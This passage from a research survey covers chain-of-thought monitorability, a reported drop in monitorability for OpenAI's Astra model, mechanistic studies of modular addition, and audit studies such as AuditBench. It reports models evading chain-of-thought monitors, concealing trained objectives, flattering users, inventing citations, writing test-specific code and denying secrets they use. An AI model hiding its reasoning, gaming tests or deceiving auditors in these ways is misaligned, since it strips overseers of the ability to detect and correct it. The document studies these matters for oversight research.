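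The words could also gradually come to mean something different to the model. Researchers can test for this by having another model rephrase the reasoning and checking whether the original model still reaches the same answer. If it does, it probably wasn't relying on a hidden meaning in the exact wording. Sheffield and colleagues cite evidence that rephrasing can moderately reduce performance, in part because it removes words that express doubt, so a drop in performance alone doesn't prove that the wording had a hidden meaning.

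Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered counting a chain of thought as readable only if it honestly represents the model's reasoning. They decided against this because people would disagree about what is honest and nobody could check it before training. They acknowledge a related limit of their definition. A readable point gives a snapshot of the computation, and several snapshots may not explain the algorithm that connects them.

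Monitoring can still work when a chain of thought is incomplete, because a monitor that looks for cheating needs only enough evidence to detect it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to hide their behaviour from monitors on tasks that they couldn't do without written reasoning. These experiments are good evidence that long reasoning is hard to disguise, but they don't cover decisions that a model can make in one pass.

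### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, this question became a public dispute over OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, identified the technique as recurrent depth and wrote that OpenAI had used it in part of the model.

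OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra on 3 September, confirms that its monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought and could evade monitors of that text when testers told it to. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in text that seems to be about something else. It also reported that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than its predecessor.

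The *Safety overview* doesn't mention the architecture, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did in a public reply to the reports. He stated that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues also defended the company by saying that it had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. These replies imply that Astra contains loops, but the details are still missing, and Pachocki promised to share more later. OpenAI had updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) several times by 29 September, but none of the listed changes concern architecture.

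If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra is nothing like a model that reasons in vectors for thousands of steps. According to Astral Codex Ten, he argues that a loop that doubles a model's depth is no worse for oversight than doubling the number of ordinary layers, and that companies have added layers for years without objection. This seems right about depth. But OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, and Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's later models may have been shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the model before it. At the usual rate of growth, even doubling the depth would have taken three to four years.

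Many of the critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Several experts told Kahn that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

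It is also unclear whether the loops caused the drop in monitorability. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to architectural changes or direct training on the chain of thought. This is possible, since a better-trained model can do more in one pass without extra depth. Astra also writes shorter chains of thought, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability can't explain the whole drop. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra can do mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes. The essay's prediction from Astra's general ability was 5 to 9 minutes. But the institute had little time for testing, and Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The essay also suggests that recent training data may contain many descriptions of how companies monitor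 their models, and a model with any architecture could learn from these.

Another possible cause is Astra's greater control over what it writes. A model with more control can leave reasoning out of its chain of thought even when its depth stays the same. In one test, models had to follow instructions about the content or style of their chain of thought. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI had earlier found that this ability increased with size in open models but declined with more reinforcement learning.

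Astra's monitorability fell after several things had changed at once, so the drop alone is weak evidence about what recurrent depth does. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with a large contribution from greater depth. Finding out would require training two versions of the model that differ only in the loops, which only OpenAI could do.

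### Judging models by results or by design

People who want to preserve readable reasoning disagree about what companies should promise. The online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" means reasoning in vectors) opens with a proposal to judge models by measured results. A company would use a model internally only if the company's monitors had caught the model even when testers tried hard to get it to do serious harm unnoticed. The monitors could use any method, including interpretability tools that read activations.

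The argument for this rule is that architecture matters only because it affects oversight. If researchers learned to read a model's vectors, there would be no reason to ban their use. The rule would also cover an ordinary transformer that had become hard to monitor because of its size or training, which a ban on certain architectures would miss. The rule's proposer thinks it is easier to persuade a company to give up a technique once there is clear evidence of harm.

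A reply in the same discussion argues that this evidence would come too late. By then the company would have paid for the training run, so its staff would have strong incentives to interpret ambiguous tests favourably. Tests also cover only misbehaviour that someone has thought of, while people who read chains of thought sometimes notice things they weren't looking for. A new architecture might do little harm at first but let hidden reasoning improve faster with each generation, so the company would depend on the architecture before tests revealed a problem. A rule about architecture avoids these difficulties because a company can apply it before training.

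Astra illustrates a weakness in each approach. A depth limit that allowed a doubling might have let it through, even though its monitorability fell substantially. A rule based only on tests would have identified the problem only after OpenAI had trained the model. The same reply therefore proposes using both rules, and suggests that companies could begin by publishing their results instead of promising a particular score.

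Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) likewise asks companies to report both the opaque serial depth of their most capable models and the results of monitorability tests. The depth reports would include unreleased prototypes, because an architecture is easier to abandon early. Companies would share the test results, for example every six months, and let outside experts check them and run their own tests. Each company would also explain in advance what evidence could convince it that a deeper architecture is safe to use. Redwood thinks outsiders could verify the reported depth without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

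## Same behaviour from different algorithms and different architectures

Opaque serial depth limits how long a computation can run between tokens, but many algorithms can fit within the same limit. Researchers have studied this closely with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where the count starts again at 12 and five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 numbers. The networks gave the same answers, but the researchers concluded that the networks used at least two different algorithms, and that one architectural setting influenced which one a network learned.

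### Two ways to add on a clock

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. On an ordinary clock, the number a has the angle 30a degrees, and the network represents it by the coordinates (cos 30a°, sin 30a°). So 9 becomes (0, −1) and 5 becomes (−0.87, 0.5).

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier study, adds the two angles by using these identities:

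cos(s + t) = cos s cos t − sin s sin t

sin(s + t) = sin s cos t + cos s sin t

For 9 and 5, the first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of 2. This method has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do that, since it multiplies value vectors by weights that also depend on the input.

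The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the same line through the centre, running from 30° to 210°. Every other answer has its own line, so the lines cut the disc into thin slices. The network has to find the right line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on, and it can do this with absolute values. If the midpoint is (x, y), a simple version calculates

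u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 9 and 5, this gives (0.18, 0.35), which is at about 63°, so the nearest number is again 2. An MLP block can calculate absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the Pizza algorithm doesn't need attention to multiply anything. Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated formulas in trained networks.

The Pizza algorithm is unreliable for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 3 is 0 and 10 + 4 is 2, but both pairs have the same midpoint, the centre. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.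 With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network's was 100%.

### Telling them apart from outside

Both kinds of network answer every sum correctly, so a user who sees only the top-ranked answer can't tell them apart. Their logits differ, however. With w = 360° divided by the amount of numbers on the clock, the logit for a candidate answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

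The table applies these formulas to four sums on an ordinary clock, all of which equal 2.

| Sum | Clock logit for 2 | Pizza logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues turned this pattern into a measure called distance irrelevance. It is close to 0 if the logit for the right answer depends mainly on how far apart the two numbers are, and closer to 1 if it doesn't. A network without learned attention scored 0.17 and an ordinary transformer 0.85. Anyone with the logits can calculate this score without looking inside the network, and Zhong and colleagues treat a low score as the decisive sign of the Pizza algorithm. So these two networks are an example of identical behaviour from different mechanisms only if "behaviour" means just the final answer.

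The other measure requires internal access because it compares how the logits respond to small changes in each number's embedding. A Pizza network first adds the two embeddings, so the same change to either has the same effect. The similarity was 99% for the network without learned attention and 33% for the ordinary transformer.

### How the attention setting changes the result

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied what they called the attention rate, α. They replaced every attention weight with

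α × (learned weight) + (1 − α) × 1

When the attention rate α is 1, the network is an ordinary transformer. When α is 0, each head only adds up what it copies from the two positions, and only the MLP block can compute anything nonlinear. Networks with a low attention rate mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate mostly learned the Clock. In wider networks, the switch from Pizza to Clock happened at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the MLP block more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number.

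The architecture makes one algorithm more likely but doesn't guarantee it. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues got a very wide transformer with ordinary attention to learn the Pizza algorithm. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

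The experiment can't show whether the attention rate affects generalisation, because Zhong and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the possible sums and discarded any network that got any of the rest wrong.

### One algorithm after all?

Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one sum with several smaller ones. For example, to add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, we can first divide each number by 3. The remainders are 0 and 2, so the answer must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Dividing 9 and 5 by 4 gives remainders of 1 and 1, so the answer must also leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11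 that meets both conditions is 2.

This can't work exactly with 59 numbers, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do an approximate version of it. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together in that circle's order, and several circles together single out one number. They calculated that the number of circles needed should grow with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and confirmed this in networks of both kinds and in MLPs without attention.

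McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm makes predictions that could have failed, although a sufficiently abstract description could fit almost any method of addition. The algorithm is compatible with much of what Zhong and colleagues claimed. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard way of searching a network of points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could carry out the algorithm's steps very differently. In Marr's terms, the disagreement is partly about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm.

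Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They grouped neurons by the circle they use and examined the inputs to all the neurons in each group. If attention had already added the angles, as the Clock requires, these inputs should form a circle. Instead, the inputs formed a filled disc in networks with either attention setting, as they would if the network had added the two embeddings. This was true even of one of the Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues published.

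This is good evidence that ordinary attention doesn't produce a pure Clock, but it doesn't show that the attention setting makes no difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the measure that compares responses to the two embeddings and found that its values for the two settings overlap, so a network's value doesn't always reveal which setting it used. But they report a very strong difference between the two sets of values as a whole. They also found that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond to the combined angle, so attention seems to do some of the multiplication. The comparison also isn't fully controlled, because they trained the networks with ordinary attention at three times the learning rate of the others.

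Researchers haven't settled on one view since. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026), which studies small transformers that do modular addition in two invented languages, still describes the standard network as a Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents the Clock and the Pizza as separate solutions, though it also cites the proposal that unifies them.

### Many explanations for one network

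The dispute about modular addition is over whether two networks use the same algorithm, but it can be just as hard to say which algorithm a single network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The MLP had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit in it.

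"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" describes a strategy for explaining a network called "where-then-what", in which researchers look for a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself and then interpret its neurons. One MLP in the paper contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR.

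One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron returns 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any value above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only values above 1.5, it computes AND. The activations are the same in both cases, and they don't determine which threshold we should use.

In the "what-then-where" approach, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that behave like its intermediate steps. For XOR, one algorithm calculates "a or b" and "a and b", and returns 1 if only "a or b" is true. Another calculates "a but not b" and "b but not a", and returns 1 if either is true. To test a candidate with an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

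For example, the algorithm with "a or b" returns 0 when both inputs are 0. If we replace only its value for "a or b" with 1, the value that step has when both inputs are 1, the algorithm returns 1, although XOR is 0 for both pairs of inputs. A network that uses this algorithm should also return 1 when we make the corresponding replacement. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed every such test. They found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' steps and parts of the network.

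The problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 with what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the what-then-where search, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Some of these circuits probably differ only by a connection that hardly matters, which would inflate the count. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has little to account for. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. But they also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that language models might be different, but think someone would have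 to show why.

Better access wouldn't solve this problem, since Méloux and colleagues already had all the weights and activations. Someone who had recovered a network's weights through queries would face the same choice among explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the choice might not matter if we only want explanations that let us predict and control behaviour. For someone who wants to know how the network really works, they recommend stricter tests, including a requirement to account for the parts that an explanation leaves out.

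### When the mapping does the work

What-then-where depends on a mapping between the network's activations and the steps of an algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, such as reading a step's value from one direction in activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the task, some mapping matches the two.

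One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. A powerful enough mapping can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's steps on its own, and produce new activations that lead to the required output. The match shows that the mapping can run the algorithm, but not that the network does.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with sentences like the one about Mary and John. In language models with random weights, which can't do the task, they found mappings that passed 100% of the interchange tests. The mappings also worked for the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training. As larger models learned the task, simpler mappings became sufficient.

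A simple mapping is therefore better evidence than a complicated one, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how simple it should be. They cite evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, so allowing only linear mappings could miss real steps in a network's computation.

The architecture of a transformer gives us some reason to prefer linear mappings. Every attention head and MLP block reads the residual stream through a weight matrix, so apart from normalisation, the next component can directly use anything that a linear mapping can extract. It would need further computation to use information that only a more complicated mapping can extract. A network with other kinds of connections might call for a different choice.

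### Comparing algorithms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without trying to identify it, so they do not have to choose an explanation.

First they make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect how it does the task, so each variant should still use the original's algorithm. They then compare internal representations by checking how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's. If models A and B use different algorithms, a variant of A should resemble A more than B does. If A and B use the same algorithm, the variant and B should be equally likely to be closer to A.

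The final score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1. Each round includes one comparison for A and one for B. Suppose the model's own variant is closer in 11 of the 20 comparisons over ten rounds. That is an average of 1.1 per round, where chance would give 1, so the congruity is 1 − |1.1 − 1| = 0.9. If the variant is closer in all 20, the average is 2 per round and the congruity is 1 − |2 − 1| = 0.

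Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers with different architectures and weights for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The test can thus detect a shared algorithm across different architectures, at least in transformers built to run a known algorithm.

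They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. If the result holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one almost twenty times as large.

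The method still depends on finding the unimportant components first. In the language models, Sun and Toneva used published circuits for this, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that such circuits may not be unique. We also can't tell from the comparison why the two families differ, because they had different training data as well as somewhat different designs.

### What universal approximation leaves out

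A common argument for ignoring architecture is that many kinds of network can represent almost any function. Universal approximation theorems show that a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function to within any margin of error above zero, everywhere in a bounded range of inputs, if the layer is wide enough. This holds for ReLU, tanh and most other nonlinear activation functions.

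A ReLU network with one input and one output can draw any line made of straight pieces, with one neuron for each kink. To approximate x² between 0 and 10, we can connect its values at every whole number with straight lines. The largest error is then 0.25, halfway between two neighbouring whole numbers. If we connect the values at every tenth instead, the largest error falls to 0.0025. By adding more neurons, we can make it as small as we like.

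The theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the range, where the architecture matters a lot. A ReLU network with one input continues in a straight line after its last kink. The network that is correct at every whole number up to 10 has a final slope of 19, so for an input of 20 it returns 100 + 10 × 19 = 290 instead of 400. The more accurate version returns 299. A tanh network eventually levels off, because each of its neurons does. Both architectures can approximate x² as closely as we like between 0 and 10, but for large enough inputs they must differ from x² and, unless the ReLU network's final slope is zero, from each other.

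The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find suitable weights, how many examples it will need, or how the network will calculate the answer. Transformers can compute parity in principle, but Hahn and Rofin explained why they have trouble learning it. Universal approximation supports the claim that architecture rarely makes a function impossible to approximate on a bounded range, but not the claim that networks with different architectures will learn the same function from the same data.

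### Whether networks converge

Different architectures might still end up with similar internals because they learn from the same world. McCracken and colleagues describe the universality hypothesis as the claim that networks trained on related tasks converge to similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture or initial weights. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broad version, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared picture of the world.

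Networks with similar representations can use different algorithms. The networks that Zhong and colleagues classified as Clocks and Pizzas both arranged their numbers in circles. Comparing only these embeddings would not have shown how the networks used the circles.

Earlier claims of universality have also failed when others checked them. McCracken and colleagues recount that one group proposed in 2023 that networks use the same algorithm for modular addition and for combining rearrangements of a list. Another group then trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. McCracken and colleagues believe their more abstract account covers both tasks, but they haven't tested it on the many mathematical structures in between.

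How similar two networks seem also depends on what we count as the same. Besides the transformers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained two kinds of MLP, one that adds the two embeddings and one that joins them end to end. The first produced the same disc as the transformers, while the second produced a torus, the surface of a ring, on which every pair of numbers has its own position. The researchers regard these results as support for universality, because flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc.

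However, the flattening discards information. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 have different positions on the torus but the same position on the disc, which is why the Pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite pairs. Treating the torus and the disc as equivalent leaves out the difference that explains these errors. Zhong and colleagues had also found that joining the embeddings instead of adding them gave radically different results, so both groups saw a large effect from this small change in architecture.

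Sun and Toneva's comparison of language models gives mixed support to the hypothesis. Pythia models of very different sizes seem to share an algorithm, but Pythia and GPT-2 don't, even though both are transformers trained on large amounts of English text. The comparison covers only one narrow task, and the models may agree more on others.

### Data against architecture

Training data can change what a network learns even when the architecture stays the same. *The Discrete-Log Clock* studies a transformer trained on modular multiplication instead of addition. There is a way to turn one task into the other. On a clock with seven numbers, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

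| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the clock | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 2 by 6, we can look up their exponents, 2 and 3, and add them. The result is 3⁵, which equals 5 on this clock, as does 2 × 6 = 12. A network can therefore multiply by placing numbers on a circle in the order of their exponents and then adding as before. Researchers who look for circles with the numbers in their ordinary order would miss this pattern. An earlier study of multiplication, which *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites, had reported no clear structure of the kind found for addition.

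Explaining the trained network requires both the data and the architecture, because the data here determine the order of the numbers and the architecture affects how the network combines them. Similarly, researchers improved generalisation on SCAN, the test with commands such as "jump twice", both by changing the architecture and by changing the training data.

Whether architecture or training data matters more depends on how much each varies among the networks being compared. If we compared a hundred nearly identical transformers trained on very different texts, the data would account for most of the differences between them. In the experiments on the attention rate, the data never changed, so it couldn't explain any of the differences. Commercial language models tend to have similar architectures and similar training data, so it is hard to separate the two effects by comparing them.

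Controlled comparisons show that architecture can change what networks learn from the same data. Olsson and colleagues changed how attention heads compute keys, and Merrill and colleagues changed a state-space model's update rule. Each change gave one-layer networks an ability they had lacked. Before Merrill and colleagues' change, the state-space model had the same weakness as transformers, so on that task a small change within one design mattered more than the difference between the two designs.

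McCracken and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that could already do its task. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned about 30 different orders for the numbers when it did modular addition on clocks with 59 to 66 numbers. It learned far fewer when they added either trainable embeddings or another layer, and they say they don't know why.

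## Audits that compare output-only and internal methods

Researchers can test whether access to a model's internals helps people find problems. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give auditors different kinds of access to the model, and count how often the auditors identify the behaviour. Because the researchers chose the behaviour, they know which answer is right. By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues found many competing circuits in one small network, nobody could say which was right.

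### The argument for internal access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) places grey-box access, which gives auditors limited internal information, between black-box and white-box access. It also describes outside-the-box access, which covers information about how developers built and tested the model, such as training data, code and documentation. An auditor could learn a model's architecture from such material without seeing its weights.

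Auditors who can see only a system's outputs face several problems. They can't test every input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also can't study the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

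With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, briefly train the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, or interpret its internals. Of these methods, only interpretation may require much knowledge of what the network's parts do. Software calculates gradients the same way for any network made of differentiable operations, whether or not it has attention heads. The value of white-box audits is therefore mostly a reason to give auditors internal access rather than a reason to study architecture.

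*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests are easy to repeat and don't depend on how the model works, and the paper holds that their results are guaranteed to match the model's behaviour in practice. That guarantee can cover only the inputs tested, and only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum access an audit needs may not be enough. Neither argument shows how much more auditors find when they have more access.

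### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that methods using sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

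The auditing game shows that auditors can find an objective that a model doesn't disclose, but it is weak evidence about what internal access contributes. Teams had different access, and a team that can search a model's training data may find signs of the objective there without examining the model's activations. If a team has both the data and the weights, its success doesn't show which it needed. To separate the two, researchers would have to give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

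Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison, and the game can't be repeated with people who already know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each investigation with no memory of the last.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some give Anthropic researchers only praise and treat everyone else normally.

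The researchers taught each behaviour either through conversations in which an assistant showed it or through 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training only had models imitate answers that didn't reveal anything, while the stronger version also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging confessions gave 56 models.

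The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model and change the target's system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). In most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The auditor investigated each target 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

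| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | Outputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with many generated prompts | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | Outputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated testing program | Outputs | 30.9% |
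| Steering towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer whose first words the auditor has chosen. All three use only inputs and outputs, but many chat interfaces don't offer them, so an auditor with this kind of "output-only" access can do more than an ordinary user.

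Sheshadri and colleagues tried four other internal tools. One used sparse autoencoders, and another used the logit lens, which reads a prediction from an intermediate layer. A third used activation oracles, which are models that describe activations in words. The fourth added a vector to the target's activations to steer it towards confessing. No internal tool did as well overall as the best output-only tools.

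The choice of prompts in this comparison favours the output-only tools. These tools did no better than plain chat until a second model wrote many varied prompts for them, whereas the autoencoders, the logit lens and the oracles each used activations from 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of particular laws may not affect the activations on a generic prompt. The results are therefore better evidence that auditors need well-chosen prompts than that outputs contain more information than activations.

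The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered success by between 3 and 4 percentage points for both kinds of model. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

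Text completion did best on models trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6%. This makes sense, because such a model may write another of these documents when asked to continue a text. If an unwanted behaviour arose in ordinary training, there might be no such documents to reproduce.

Internal tools helped the auditor in some cases but not others. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. Using chat alone, the auditor discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With sparse autoencoders, it noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 attempts. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two output-only tools. For a model that praised Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped, but user sampling with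 generated prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. When the target model wrote the user's messages, the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the idea of comparing employees of different companies.

An auditor can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. One audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code for the particular tests. The autoencoders revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. When given a tool that steered models towards honesty, the auditor followed false leads because the steering often produced false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what an auditor achieves with it the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable auditor might get different results from the same tools.

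*Introspection Adapters (2026)* has since reported better results on AuditBench than any of these output-only or internal methods. The method trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. Auditors need access to the weights to add the adapter, but they then read the model's answers as text.

### Secrets a model denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues studied models that use a piece of information but deny having it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). A smaller language model had to guess that information, sometimes with help from an output-only or internal method.

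In the Taboo task, the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. The auditor can sometimes guess the word from the hints alone in ordinary conversations. Every method mostly failed when the auditor asked for the word directly. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and prefilling worked better when the auditor asked for it in another language.

In the second task, the prompt contains an instruction in Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The instruction might be to answer in Polish or use exactly three sentences. The model follows it but refuses to reveal it. The auditor gets five guesses, which GPT-4 scores by how close they are in meaning to the real instruction. Prefilling and user sampling worked more than 90% of the time when the auditor asked directly.

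In the third task, the model answers questions about health or lifestyle as if it knew whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing. Prefilling and user sampling again had success rates above 90%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Internal methods did less well on direct questions in the second and third tasks, though still better than reading the answers alone. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it, so the secret may not appear in the activations during a refusal. In ordinary conversations, where the model has to use the secret, tokens and features read from its activations improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, the same information was taken from the original model, which hadn't learned the secret, and it generally didn't help. This shows that the improvement came from what the model had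 learned rather than from giving the auditor more text.

An earlier version of the experiment made internal methods look better than they were. The Taboo and gender models were trained on few examples, nearly all about the secret, so their activations were biased towards it even when it was irrelevant. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data and found that the internal methods' advantage on Taboo had been unrealistic.

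The same problem could affect AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make a hidden behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually. They also trained their models to resist prompts and prefilling, but not to resist methods that read activations. Both facts should have favoured the internal tools, yet these tools still did worse. But text completion had an unusual advantage on the models trained on documents, so we can't predict from the ranking which tools would work best on a behaviour that nobody implanted.

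### Bias that output tests missed

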